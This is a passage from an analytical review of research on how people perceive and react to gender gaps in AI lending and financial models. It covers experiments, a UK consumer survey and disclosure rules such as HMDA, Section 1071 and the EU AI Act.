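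Overall, participants chose the fair model about 44 per cent of the time for clients and 40 per cent for themselves. Gaba and colleagues describe them as 3.25 times more likely to choose it for a client, which does not fit those percentages. That figure is probably a ratio of odds from a regression, and it doesn't describe the average participant. In a later experiment by the same team, the shares were 39.4 per cent for clients and 39.1 per cent for participants themselves. Acting for another person weakened self-interest, but it didn't reliably lead participants to choose the fair model more often.

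### Text, bar charts and warnings

The format of the returns also seemed to affect people's choices. In the main experiment, people who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent for people who saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to subtract one return from another, while people looking at a chart focus on the tallest bar.

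The follow-up experiment, which tried eight wordings and four chart designs, did not repeat this result. People chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7 per cent) than with text (41.0 per cent). The researchers argue that the two results don't conflict, because the follow-up used only two sizes of gap and the main experiment used many. They may be right, but with about 200 people in each format, a 15-point advantage for text at those two sizes would almost certainly have shown up, while the small difference observed could easily be due to chance. A bank can't assume that customers will pay more attention to a gap if it presents the figures in text rather than charts.

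Other design choices may have more influence. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compares five tools that use graphics to explain a model's predictions to people without expertise. The better people understood biased models, the less they trusted them. But changing a graphic so that the model seemed less biased raised trust, even when people still understood the model well. A company could therefore gain trust by changing only how it presents its model.

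Gaba's team tested explicit warnings by showing bar charts to 209 people. Some charts had no warning, while others had the words "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the models.

| | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| No warning | 38.0% |
| Warning on the biased model | 54.2% |
| Warning on the fair model | 25.4% |

The false warning put people off a model whose chart showed equal returns for women and men. Some participants may have read the warning and skipped the chart. Others may have assumed that whoever wrote the warning knew of some unfairness that didn't appear in the returns, which would be a reasonable assumption about a label on a real product.

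People rely on labels so heavily that a wrong one could drive customers away from the fairer of two lenders. People can also disagree about which label is right. For example, the hypothetical lender described earlier passes the four-fifths rule despite a large equal opportunity gap.

### What the investment choices can establish

Gaba and colleagues modelled their task on the trust game, in which people risk real money, but they paid all participants the same amount whatever they chose. The results are therefore closer to stated preferences than to behavioural trust. Giving up 30 percentage points of imaginary profit for the sake of equality cost participants no money, so the experiment may overstate how often people would do it with their savings.

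The statistical tests also exaggerate the precision of the two smaller experiments. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples from their own participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and calculated the share of fair choices in each sample. This is a standard way to see how much a result might vary with different participants. They then treated the samples as if each were a new observation. In the experiment on wordings and chart designs, the count was:

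100 samples × 2 genders × 12 formats × 4 sets of returns = 9,600 observations

Subtracting the 96 averages that the test estimated leaves 9,504, exactly the number of degrees of freedom in the published result. But only 410 people took part. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of 100 would have made the results look even more certain without adding any participants.

The main experiment has a milder form of this problem. Its regression used individual choices, and the paper describes no adjustment for each person making 48 of them. The largest differences would still be statistically significant after such an adjustment. Even if everyone had made the same choice in all 48 rounds, so that each person counted only once, the 15-point difference between text and charts would be about five times its standard error, and the difference between women and men would be more than four times its standard error.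 The effects of the warnings are also probably too large to be due to chance.

### Repeated loan applications

A bank's customers can often only keep applying to the lender or give up, because they can't choose a fair alternative from a list. In *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) turned this decision into a game with small real payments.

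Each of 809 US participants played the owner of a small business and received a random credit score and a random group, red or blue. They started with 600 coins and could apply for a loan up to ten times. Each application cost 50 coins, and each approval brought 100. After each round, players saw the lender's decision on their own application and its approvals, by group, for more than 1,000 simulated applicants. They had to apply once, but could then leave at any time and keep their coins, worth $1.50 per 500.

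The lender treated the groups equally in one version and favoured the red group in the other. The table also shows how much an application would gain or lose on average.

| | Chance of approval | Average result, in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, high score | 70% | +20 |
| Equal treatment, low score | 30% | −20 |
| Favoured group, high score | 90% | +40 |
| Favoured group, low score | 40% | −10 |
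| Disfavoured group, high score | 50% | 0 |
| Disfavoured group, low score | 20% | −30 |

Overall, Gemalmaz and Yin found no clear difference between the two versions in how long people kept applying or how fair they thought the lender was. But the favoured and disfavoured groups reacted in opposite ways. People in the disfavoured group applied about 0.69 fewer times than people whose lender treated the groups equally (p = 0.023). People in the favoured group applied about 0.58 more times, although that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

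The disfavoured group also rated the lender 0.68 points less fair on a scale from 6 to 30. Players with the lowest credit scores rated it about 2 points fairer when it favoured their group than when it treated the groups equally. Self-interest can therefore affect people's ratings of fairness as well as their actions.

Players with low scores lost money on average by applying, even when the lender favoured them. People who described themselves as willing to take risks applied more often, so some low scorers probably kept applying because they enjoyed the gamble. The number of applications is therefore an imperfect measure of trust.

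### The gap or one's own chances?

In that experiment, anyone in the disfavoured group had both a worse chance of a loan and evidence that the other group was doing better. To separate the two, Gemalmaz and Yin ran a second experiment with 636 new people. All of them belonged to the red group and had the same chances of approval, 70 per cent with a high score and 30 per cent with a low one. Only the blue group's chances varied, being the same as the red group's, lower (50 and 20 per cent) or higher (90 and 40 per cent).

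The players kept applying for about as long in all three versions. In the two experiments combined, a 20-point improvement in a player's own chance of approval was associated with about 0.75 more applications. Being in the disfavoured group made almost no further difference. Its estimated effect was −0.01 applications, with a margin of error of about half an application either way.

People's own chances of approval also account for most of the reaction in the first experiment. Compared with equal treatment, the disfavoured group's chance of approval was 20 points lower for high scorers and 10 points lower for low scorers, an average of 15 points. By the combined estimate, a drop of that size would reduce applications by about 0.56, compared with the observed reduction of 0.69.

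Players rated the lender as fairest when it favoured the other group. Some explained that most people with high scores were getting loans, or that people with low scores still had a chance. Since the red group's approval rate stayed the same, a lender that favoured the blue group also approved more applicants overall, about 58 per cent instead of 50 per cent. The combined analysis suggests that approving more people raised the lender's fairness ratings, and so did favouring the player's own group. A bank that publishes approval rates by gender also shows customers how readily it lends, and they may react to that as much as to the gap between men and women.

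The researchers also asked players how much fairness mattered to them, with statements such as "I would only use an AI system if it is fair to everyone." Players who agreed more strongly with these statements left sooner and thought the lender was less fair. But the researchers found no sign that these players reacted more than others to actual bias. These players may have been more suspicious of AI lenders in general.

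These findings make it harder to predict how borrowers would respond to a biased lender. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates applicants who may leave after repeated unjust rejections, or after seeing that the lender refuses their group more often. The game supports the idea that people leave when their own prospects are poor, but gives little support to the idea that they leave because of the group figures alone. Either way, if members of the disfavoured group had worse chances, the group would shrink among the lender's applicants, and the lender would have fewer of their records to train its next model on.

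### When people could improve their credit scores

Players in the 2022 game could not change their credit scores, but in three experiments from 2024 the same researchers let people invest in a better score as well as decide whether to keep applying. Players again saw approvals by group after every round, and in the unfair version the groups' approval rates differed by 20 percentage points.

This time, bias did not change how often people applied or how willing they were to invest in improving their scores. People in the disadvantaged group could still think the model less fair, particularly when it was harder for people with low starting scores to improve.

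The results may differ from those of 2022 because people who could improve their chances had a reason to stay, or because the gap was smaller. In the earlier game, the gap was 40 points for players with high scores and 20 points for those with low scores. If a 20-point gap left the disadvantaged group 10 points worse off than under equal treatment, the 2022 estimate implies a drop of only about 0.4 applications, which is hard to detect. The two sets of experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which one mattered.

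The third of the 2024 experiments used people's actual gender instead of an invented group. This was an important check because a woman who sees a lender favour men may connect it with earlier discrimination, and people have no such history with an invented group. Among the 416 participants, a gender gap still did not change how often people applied.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If 416 people had taken part in the 2022 experiment instead of 809, a drop of 0.69 applications would probably not have been statistically significant.

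### Taking money from a banker

Bystanders' actions can show what people think of a gap between groups when their own loans are not at stake. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020) describes an experiment of this kind with 1,828 people in the UK. The Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy, ran it with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a body created to advise the UK government.

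Other participants first played bankers and chose between two strategies. Bank A used ordinary financial information, such as salary and debt, and earned the banker £5. Bank B used advanced computing and a wider range of personal data, and earned the banker £6.50. Each of the 1,828 spectators then saw one banker who had chosen A and one who had chosen B, and could move money between them at no cost to themselves. The researchers carried out one in five of these decisions with real payments.

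Some spectators read only the neutral description of Bank B. Others also read that the bank used information linked to gender, such as salary and occupation, and so "may end up offering different levels of credit to men and women". The added text did not give the size of the difference or identify which gender would get less.

Spectators moved an average of 28p from Bank B's banker to Bank A's under the neutral description, and 63p when they read about gender. The increase of 35p has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14p to 55p. Similar warnings about ethnicity and social media data did not have reliably different effects from the gender warning.

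Moving 75p would have given each banker £5.75, but the average spectator in each group moved less than that. Some people who moved money may only have wanted to even out the earnings, so the clearest evidence of punishment is the share of spectators who left Bank B's banker with less than Bank A's.

| What the spectator did | Neutral description | Description mentioning gender |
|---|---|---|
| Moved nothing | 21.3% | 17.4% |
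| Moved less than 75p to Bank A's banker | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Moved 75p, making their pay equal | 18.6% | 16.1% |
| Moved more than 75p to Bank A's banker | 17.5% | 31.8% |
| Moved money to Bank B's banker | 28.5% | 21.4% |

Mentioning gender made spectators about 14 percentage points more likely to go beyond equal pay. Even so, a fifth of them rewarded the banker whose choice might lead to different credit for women and men.

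To judge the size of this reaction, the Behavioural Insights Team asked spectators to imagine that Bank B was registered in the Cayman Islands and paid no UK corporation tax. Those who had read the neutral description said they would move 155p, 127p more than they had moved before. By that standard, the possible gender gap bothered people about 27 per cent as much as tax avoidance. The comparison is rough, because the tax decision involved no real money and people may punish more freely when nobody loses anything.

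Spectators who thought the algorithm was more accurate reacted less strongly. They rated the accuracy of the advanced techniques on an 11-point scale, and each extra point was associated with taking about 13p less from Bank B's banker. A difference of two or three points was therefore as large as the effect of mentioning gender. This is a correlation, and people who like technology may both trust its accuracy and object less to its use. The result also needs some caution because the report gives two versions of the accuracy question, one of which swaps the letters of the banks.

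The researchers then asked spectators to suppose that Bank B was more accurate. Among those who had read about gender, people who already believed in its accuracy said they would take less from its banker, while people who hadn't believed in it barely changed their decision. A bank that defends a gender gap by pointing to its model's accuracy may therefore persuade mainly customers who already believe the model is accurate.

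Women seemed to react about 26p more strongly than men to the gender description, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.165). CDEI's summary of the experiment, *Public attitudes on the fair use of data and algorithms in finance* (2020), nonetheless reports that those most at risk of discrimination feel most strongly about it, though it notes that the evidence is inconclusive. It also states that people were less concerned about social media data than about data linked to sex or ethnicity. But in the full results, the average punishment was largest for social media data, although the differences between the three warnings could be due to chance.

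### Why actions and ratings diverge

Trust ratings and actions usually move in the same direction, but not always by the same amount. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated an unhelpful AI assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice in 61 per cent of their final decisions. This is partly because ratings and actions measure different things. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case.

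Self-interest is the most obvious reason for people to act against their own fairness ratings. Suppose a man and a woman each have £10,000 with an adviser that earns men 25 per cent a year and women 15 per cent, and both think this unfair. Customers without the adviser earn 10 per cent. The man would lose £1,500 a year by leaving, and even the woman, whom the adviser treats worse, would lose £500. Both therefore have good reason to complain about the adviser and keep using it.

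Their choices would change if a rival offered 20 per cent to everyone. The woman could then gain £500 by switching, while the man would lose £500. Even if opinions of the first adviser did not change, its female customers would now have a reason to leave. The women in the investment experiment had an equal alternative on the same screen, which helps explain why they so often chose the fair model when the bias was against them. In the loan game, the only alternative to a biased lender was no lender.

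The investment experiment also left out the effort of leaving a real bank. The Behavioural Insights Team points out that few customers switch financial providers even when they are unhappy, so a bank that lost few customers after publishing a gender gap would be wrong to conclude that its customers didn't mind. Departures wouldn't necessarily show that customers objected to the gap either, since some may leave only because the figures show that their own chances are poor.

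People who judge on behalf of others have no loan at stake and no account to move, so their decisions better reflect what they think is fair but are less useful for predicting what customers will do. A spectator could take money from Bank B's banker without giving anything up, while a customer who wanted to punish the same bank might have to turn down its loan.

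## Do people understand the group figures they are shown?

People often misread figures about how a lender treats women and men. In one loan experiment, fewer than half of those who saw a gender gap could say which gender the algorithm favoured.

### Which gender did the algorithm favour?

Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, asked 594 people to imagine applying to their bank for a large loan. They read that the bank's algorithm used details such as age, gender, marital status, race, salary and loan history. They then saw what percentage of each group had mistakenly received a loan, meaning that they got one but could not repay it.

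In one version, the figure was 10.8 per cent for men and 6.2 per cent for women. In another, it was almost the same for both. A third showed a gap between married and single people instead. All three also listed nearly identical figures for three age groups.

At the end, participants said which group they thought the algorithm had favoured. Utz counted "men" as the right answer for the first version, because more men had received loans they should not have had.

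| Participants' answer | Men 10.8%, women 6.2% | Men 8.3%, women 8.4% |
|---|---|---|
| It favoured men | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| It favoured women | 28.9% | 23.9% |
| It treated all groups equally | Not reported | 30.3% |

Even these results overstate how well people understood the disclosure. When the figures were nearly equal, 29.4 per cent of people still said that the algorithm favoured men, perhaps because they expected it to. Showing a gap raised that share by only about 18 percentage points.

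Utz then ran a second experiment with 399 people and a wider gap, 12.8 per cent for men and 4.2 per cent for women. This time, 76.6 per cent of those shown this gap correctly said that the algorithm made it easier for men to get a loan, and 14.9 per cent said it made it easier for women. Of those who saw nearly equal figures, 58.6 per cent recognised that the algorithm hardly distinguished between men and women.

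Utz widened the gap, removed the age groups and reworded the answers at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. The new answers mentioned getting a loan "even if they cannot pay it back". This wording, which customers would not see on a bank's website, may have helped people work out what the percentages meant.

### Why these figures are easy to read backwards

A higher error rate usually means worse treatment, as it would if a hospital made more mistakes with men. In Utz's experiments, the error was a loan that the applicant should not have received, so readers had to understand that a higher rate suggested the bank was more lenient. Utz mentions that some may have seen it as worse treatment after all, because a loan that someone can't repay leaves them in debt.

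Even a careful reader could not be sure that the algorithm favoured men. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to an invented lender, and the percentages are shares of all applicants:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 850 | 700 |
| of these, approved | 765 (90%) | 490 (70%) |
| Would default | 150 | 300 |
| of these, approved | 62 (41%) | 108 (36%) |
| Mistaken loans as a share of all applicants | 6.2% | 10.8% |

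This lender produces exactly the figures in Utz's first experiment, yet it approves women at a higher rate than men, both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default. Men receive more mistaken loans only because twice as many male applicants would default. So someone who answered that the algorithm favoured women could have been right.

Other fairness measures are also hard for non-experts. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, gave each of 349 adults one of four rules for fair hiring and tested whether they could apply it. The average score was 53 per cent, not far above what guessing would have produced, since most questions had only two possible answers.

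The hardest rule to understand required an employer to reject the same share of qualified women as of qualified men. After allowing for education, people who read it scored 11 points lower than those who read a rule about equal rates of job offers. Several did not understand why an employer would reject qualified people. The rule is the equal opportunity criterion stated in terms of rejections. A lender might make the same information clearer by reporting the shares of creditworthy women and creditworthy men it approves, but the researchers did not test that wording.

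People's confidence that they understood a rule was unrelated to their scores. A bank therefore has to test customers to find out whether they understand a disclosure, rather than just ask them.

### How fair the algorithms seemed

Utz also asked participants how strongly they agreed that the algorithm "disadvantages certain groups", and how permissible it was for an algorithm to make such decisions. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more discriminatory on the first and more permissible on the second.

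| | Men, equal figures | Men, gap | Women, equal figures | Women, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory, first experiment | 4.49 | 5.20 | 5.00 | 5.06 |
| Discriminatory, second experiment | 4.20 | 5.24 | 4.65 | 5.28 |
| Permissible, first experiment | 3.97 | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.48 |
| Permissible, second experiment | 3.68 | 3.43 | 3.50 | 3.31 |

Utz had predicted that women would judge the algorithm favouring men more harshly than men did, but they did not. Women did find the algorithm with nearly equal figures more discriminatory than men did. In the first experiment, women rated that nearly equal algorithm about the same as the one favouring men. The only algorithm they found clearly worse was the one favouring married people, which they rated 5.47.

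Utz suggests that women may be more alert to bias because they experience more discrimination, and warns that publishing equal figures may not be enough to win their trust. But participants had also read that the algorithm used gender, marital status and race. Those who objected to this could reasonably say the algorithm disadvantaged certain groups, whatever its error rates. So these results don't show how women would react to equal figures from a model that doesn't use gender.

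In both experiments, the gap between the groups' figures had no reliable effect on how permissible participants found the algorithm. Average ratings were below the midpoint even when the figures were equal, so many participants seem to have disliked the idea of an algorithm deciding on loans at all.

The result changed when Utz looked only at people in the second experiment who had correctly identified what the figures showed. Among them, permissibility was 3.62 with equal figures and 3.18 with the gap, a statistically significant difference. Utz concludes that people must understand the discrimination before it affects what they will permit. That is plausible, but this comparison is no longer randomised, because it selects people by their answers. Those who correctly recognised equal treatment may already have trusted algorithms more than those who correctly recognised bias.

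### Error rates and a person's own result

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment outside finance that compared the effect of showing people group figures with the effect of telling them the algorithm's decision about them. In the experiment, 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged an algorithm that supposedly decided who would earn a qualification for better-paid work.

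Some workers saw very unequal error rates by gender, age and race, including 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women. Others saw rates of about 6 per cent for every group. Each worker then learned whether they had passed, which the researchers had decided at random.

Failing lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered it by about 0.4. Women reacted more strongly than men to failing, but showed no sign of reacting more strongly to the unequal rates. Similarly, players in the loan game described earlier responded mainly to their own chances of approval. If bank customers react the same way, their opinions of a lender will depend more on whether they got a loan than on any table of results by gender.

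The comparison may understate how much people care about group differences. Workers had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing, but the description did not explain what kind of error the percentages measured. More errors with women could mean wrongly failing them or wrongly passing them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attentive participants may have wondered which it was. A clearly stated disadvantage might have lowered the ratings further.

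The unequal rates also lowered the fairness rating by about half a point more when workers read that the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked than when they read that it published nothing. The researchers suggest that transparency may lead people to expect a fairer system.

### When people accept a gap

People may tolerate a gap if they think it reflects a real difference between the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied this as "inframarginality" in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. They use the term for any difference in the groups' data that affects a model's results, a broader meaning than it has in lending research. Their scenario was a hospital that used AI to detect cancer in patients of two unnamed races.

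In one question, participants read that a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88 per cent accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78 per cent accurate. They then rated the fairness of three models trained on both races:

- 88 per cent accurate for both races
- 83 per cent accurate for both races
- 88 per cent accurate for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B

Participants preferred a combined model that was equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no information about the separate models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants on average gave the highest rating to the combined model that kept the difference. This is surprising, because the equally accurate model would have helped patients of Race B without making anyone else worse off. The researchers think participants judged the combined model by whether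 it departed from the separate ones.

These judgements depended on how much training data each group had. Participants had no clear preference among the three options when the group with more accurate results had 3 or 20 times as much data as the other, but they more clearly preferred to keep the difference when that group had less data. They seem to have been more willing to accept a gap when cancer was harder to detect in one group than when the hospital had collected too little data about that group.

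By analogy, bank customers might accept a lower approval rate for women if women's lower incomes explained it, but not if the lender had trained its model mostly on men. The study is weak evidence for this. It was about the accuracy of a diagnosis, which everybody wants to be high, whereas approval rates concern who gets a loan. Only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey met the researchers' conditions for inclusion, and 52 of those rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Unlike many bank customers, they knew why the amount of training data matters. They also had to infer the reason for the gap, because nobody told them.

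### Explaining a single decision

A much larger experiment tested explanations of individual credit decisions, not group-level disclosure. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five imaginary credit card applications. Participants earned money for correctly accepting or challenging each decision.

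In the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), one explanation shown to participants listed all the data available to the algorithm and compared them with averages for past applicants, such as an income of £43,166. The experiment shows how extra information can mislead people, but it can't show how they understand a gender gap, because no message gave separate results for women and men.

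Two of the five decisions were correct, and more than 90 per cent of participants accepted them whichever explanation they saw. The other three were wrongful refusals. In the first, the algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant information, including an income of £280,000. The table shows what share of participants challenged each refusal after seeing all the available data, and by how many percentage points that share changed with other explanations.

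| Explanation | Wrong data | Relied on one factor | Ignored relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the available data | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Only the factors used, and their importance | +2 | −6 | −11 |
| The factors used, with averages and sources | +2 | −6 | −15 |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 0 | −18 | −20 |

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. To spot the incorrect data, participants had to notice a mismatch between the applicant's profile and the explanation, which may have been easier when the explanation listed fewer items. To challenge the other two refusals, they had to ask whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense. Reading the reasoning may have led them to check only whether the algorithm had followed it. The experiment was not designed to test either idea.

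The two flawed rules were also more a matter of judgement than the wrong data was. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if their own model predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A participant who thought recent debt collection was reason enough to refuse someone with a high income was not necessarily being careless.

People who saw how the algorithm worked were more confident that they could challenge a bad decision, although they were worse at it overall. About 72 per cent of those who saw all the available data felt confident, and the other explanations raised that share by 4 to 6 percentage points. Men and women judged the decisions equally well. If disclosing figures by gender has a similar effect, a bank that describes its model in detail to explain a gap could leave customers feeling better informed but less likely to question it.

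### Warning people who make lending decisions

People who use a model's advice can also be told about its gender gap. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 350 people online to play this role. Each participant saw ten loan applicants and a model's prediction of whether each would repay on time. The researchers had biased the model so that it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men but only two of the five women. For some participants the model used gender directly, while for others it used the applicant's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges.

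Participants then learned about the four-fifths rule. They read that the model had accepted 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, and so had violated the rule. After that they judged ten more applicants.

This warning alone had no statistically significant effect on how fair participants thought the model was or on their decisions. When the model used universities, some participants also learned which colleges were associated with women. More of these participants recognised that the model was unfair, but their decisions still did not become clearly fairer.

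Other participants saw how much each fact about an applicant had contributed to the prediction. Before any warning, these explanations made people accept fewer women, even when they noticed that the model was using gender. The warning led them to accept more women again. But their decisions were not clearly fairer than those of people who had received neither explanations nor a warning, so the warning seems mostly to have undone the explanations' harm. Some people deferred to the model even after learning about the gap, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

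The experiment could have missed a modest effect of the warning. Each group without explanations had only about 50 people, who each judged five women before the warning and five after it. The warning also did not identify which women the model had misjudged, so participants who wanted to correct the gap had to guess whom to accept. By contrast, a short label marking a model as unfair strongly influenced people in the investment experiment described earlier, where they could simply choose the other model.

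### Blaming the algorithm

People's reactions to a price difference also depend on who they think is responsible for it. Duani, Barasch and Morwitz (2024), in *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, found that people thought prices that varied by age, gender or similar characteristics were fairer when an algorithm set them than when a person did. They felt less judged by an algorithm and thought its decisions were less exploitative and more justified.

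The University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* describes one study in which more than 350 people imagined looking for insurance and finding an article that revealed the insurer's prices depended on customers' personal characteristics. Some read that a sales manager set the prices, and others that an automated algorithm did. Those who read about the algorithm rated the prices as fairer and were more likely to say they would buy.

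The algorithm's advantage disappeared when prices varied over time instead of between people. According to USC Marshall's *Research* (2024), people preferred a human to set prices when the aim was to help disadvantaged groups. A bank that offered women better terms to make up for past disadvantage might therefore gain nothing by saying that an algorithm set them.

Participants judged deliberate price differences, which are closer to disparate treatment than to the gap a gender-blind model might produce. Even so, the finding suggests that a bank could make a gender gap seem more acceptable by attributing it to software, without explaining or reducing it. Duani warns that customers may then be less likely to complain about practices they would normally consider unjust, and argues that regulators should watch such companies closely.

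### What a readable disclosure needs

The closest test of how to make a disclosure readable was about pay. British employers with at least 250 staff must publish the gap between women's and men's average hourly pay. In *Presenting gender pay gap figures to the public*, Hacohen, Wittels and Mohan (2018) showed 2,325 UK adults the figures for three invented retailers, with gaps of 3, 18 and 37 per cent. One group saw percentages as they appeared on an early version of the government's website, and the other participants each saw one of four new designs.

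The best design used pictures of coins to show how much women earned for every pound men earned, such as 82p, alongside figures for other companies in the sector. People who saw it understood the gap best and distinguished most clearly between the retailers with large and small gaps. A bar chart that included the other companies' figures also helped people tell those retailers apart but did not improve their understanding, and a bar chart without those figures did neither.

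Unlike the bar chart, the coins expressed the gap in money and stated what women earned instead of how much less they earned than men. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

Together with the loan experiments, this suggests that a lender should state four things. Researchers have tested them to very different degrees:

| What the lender should state | What researchers have tested |
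|---|---|
| Which result is good for the customer | Not tested separately. Utz made this clearer in the second experiment but changed other things too. |
| How the gap compares with other lenders' | Tested for pay, where comparisons helped people tell employers apart. |
| How large the gap is, in familiar terms | Partly tested for pay, using money together with new wording. |
| Why the gap exists | Tested only indirectly, with imaginary medical AI. |

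For example, the hypothetical lender described earlier could write:

*We approved 48 of every 100 women who applied for a loan and 60 of every 100 men. On average, other lenders approved 55 women and 58 men. Shorter credit histories explain about 5 points of our 12-point gap. We do not yet know what explains the rest.*

The explanation and the figures for other lenders are invented. People would be much less likely to reverse the meaning of such a statement than that of a rate of mistaken loans, because most loan applicants want to be approved. The statement would still leave out this lender's larger equal opportunity gap, which the lender could only estimate and many customers might struggle to understand.

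Customers would also have to rely on the lender's explanation for the gap. A lender could accurately attribute the gap to short credit histories, but the gap would still be unfair if the lender marks applicants down for those histories more than their risk justifies.

None of these experiments gave customers all four pieces of information about a financial company. The table in the robo-adviser experiment lacked only a reason for the gap, but the researchers did not report testing whether participants had read the table correctly.

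## Surveys and published lending data

In a large survey for the UK's financial regulator, consumers worried less about biased AI than about any other risk they were asked to rate. Some US and EU rules require firms to record how different groups fare, but apart from US mortgage data, few of these figures reach the public. Good evidence shows that customers respond to published information about real banks, but that information is about complaints rather than gender gaps.

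### What UK consumers think of AI in finance

In April 2026 the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a current or savings account. The FCA commissioned the research, published as *AI Consumer Research*, for the Mills Review, a study of AI's long-term effects on retail finance. Only 26 per cent of respondents thought that tools such as ChatGPT provided reliable financial information or advice, compared with 57 per cent of those who had used AI for their own finances.

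Trust also depended on the task. These answers concern AI tools in general:

| Do you trust AI tools to... | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| explain things clearly | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| give useful guidance | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| admit when they don't know something | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| avoid giving misleading information | 16% | 61% | 23% |
| handle personal information responsibly | 15% | 61% | 24% |

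Respondents then used a seven-point scale to rate their concern about 12 risks of using more AI in financial services. The risk that AI would "be biased and treat people unfairly based on their background" received one of the three highest ratings from 42 per cent of respondents, the lowest share for any risk. The next lowest was 55 per cent, for decisions becoming harder to understand, and the highest was 68 per cent, for misuse of personal data.

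The low ranking doesn't show that customers would ignore a gender gap at their own bank. Many people may expect bias to harm somebody else, whereas fraud and data misuse could harm anyone. The question also did not mention gender, and some women may not think of their gender as part of their "background".

The FCA's published results compare how many of 12 risks women and men were highly concerned about, but not their concern about bias specifically. Women were highly concerned about 8.59 risks on average and men about 8.11. The published average for everyone is 8.36, but the figures for individual risks imply about 7.2. The discrepancy would be explained if the published averages left out people with no high concerns, who would then make up about 14 per cent of the sample. If so, the comparison between women and men also leaves out the least worried people of each gender.

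Women were also less willing to use AI. If it were available, 33 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men said they would use AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations. Only 17 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men said they would use AI that acted on its own within limits they had set. Fear of gender bias is one possible reason for the gap, but the survey did not test it.

### Why worried customers may stay

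The survey measured concern about AI, not whether people would leave a bank that used it. People who already used AI for personal finance did so despite a high level of concern about 7.07 of the 12 risks on average, though they worried less than other people.

A general worry about AI gives a customer no reason to prefer one bank to another. If she believes all lenders use similar software, she won't expect moving her account to protect her. She may not know whether her bank uses AI to assess her, and without published figures she can't tell which lender treats women better. If she has a fixed-rate mortgage, she may also have to pay a charge to leave early.

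Respondents could choose up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their finances. The most popular were clear rules to protect them if something went wrong (32 per cent) and a proven record of accuracy (30 per cent), while 24 per cent chose nothing on the list. None of the options concerned results for different groups, so the survey can't show whether disclosing those results would reassure people.

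### Who must report results by gender

Three sets of rules cover different kinds of lending and send the information to different places:

| Rules | What firms report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| US mortgage disclosure | Decisions on individual applications, with applicants' sex | Regulators, who publish most of it |
| US small-business lending rule | Decisions on individual applications, with owners' sex | The CFPB, from 2029; publication undecided |
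| EU AI Act | A system's performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | The firm using the system, from December 2027 |

Under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, lenders have reported applicants' sex since 1990. The public records identify the lender and include its decision, the loan amount and the applicant's income, so anyone with the necessary skills can compare a lender's approval rates for women and men. Joint applications from a woman and a man complicate the comparison because the decision applies to both.

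Mortgage data can reveal a gap but usually can't explain it. The public files leave out credit scores and don't follow repayment, so they can't be used to calculate an equal opportunity gap or check calibration. The CFPB cautions in *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that such data omit some legitimate reasons for lending decisions. Regulators therefore examine more information before deciding whether a lender has broken the law.

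Neither US reporting rule covers consumer credit cards or personal loans, the kinds of credit involved in the Apple Card complaints and the audit by Coots and colleagues.

### The small-business lending rule

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law on financial regulation, requires lenders to report credit applications from small businesses and businesses owned by women or minorities. One aim is to help enforce fair lending law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules in 2023, but lenders challenged them in court and the Bureau narrowed them in May 2026, before they had taken full effect.

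| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lender must report if, in each of two consecutive years, it makes at least | 100 covered loans | 1,000 covered loans |
| Business counts as small if its annual revenue is at most | $5 million | $1 million |
| Reasons for refusal | Required | Not required |
| Interest rates and other pricing | Required | Not required |

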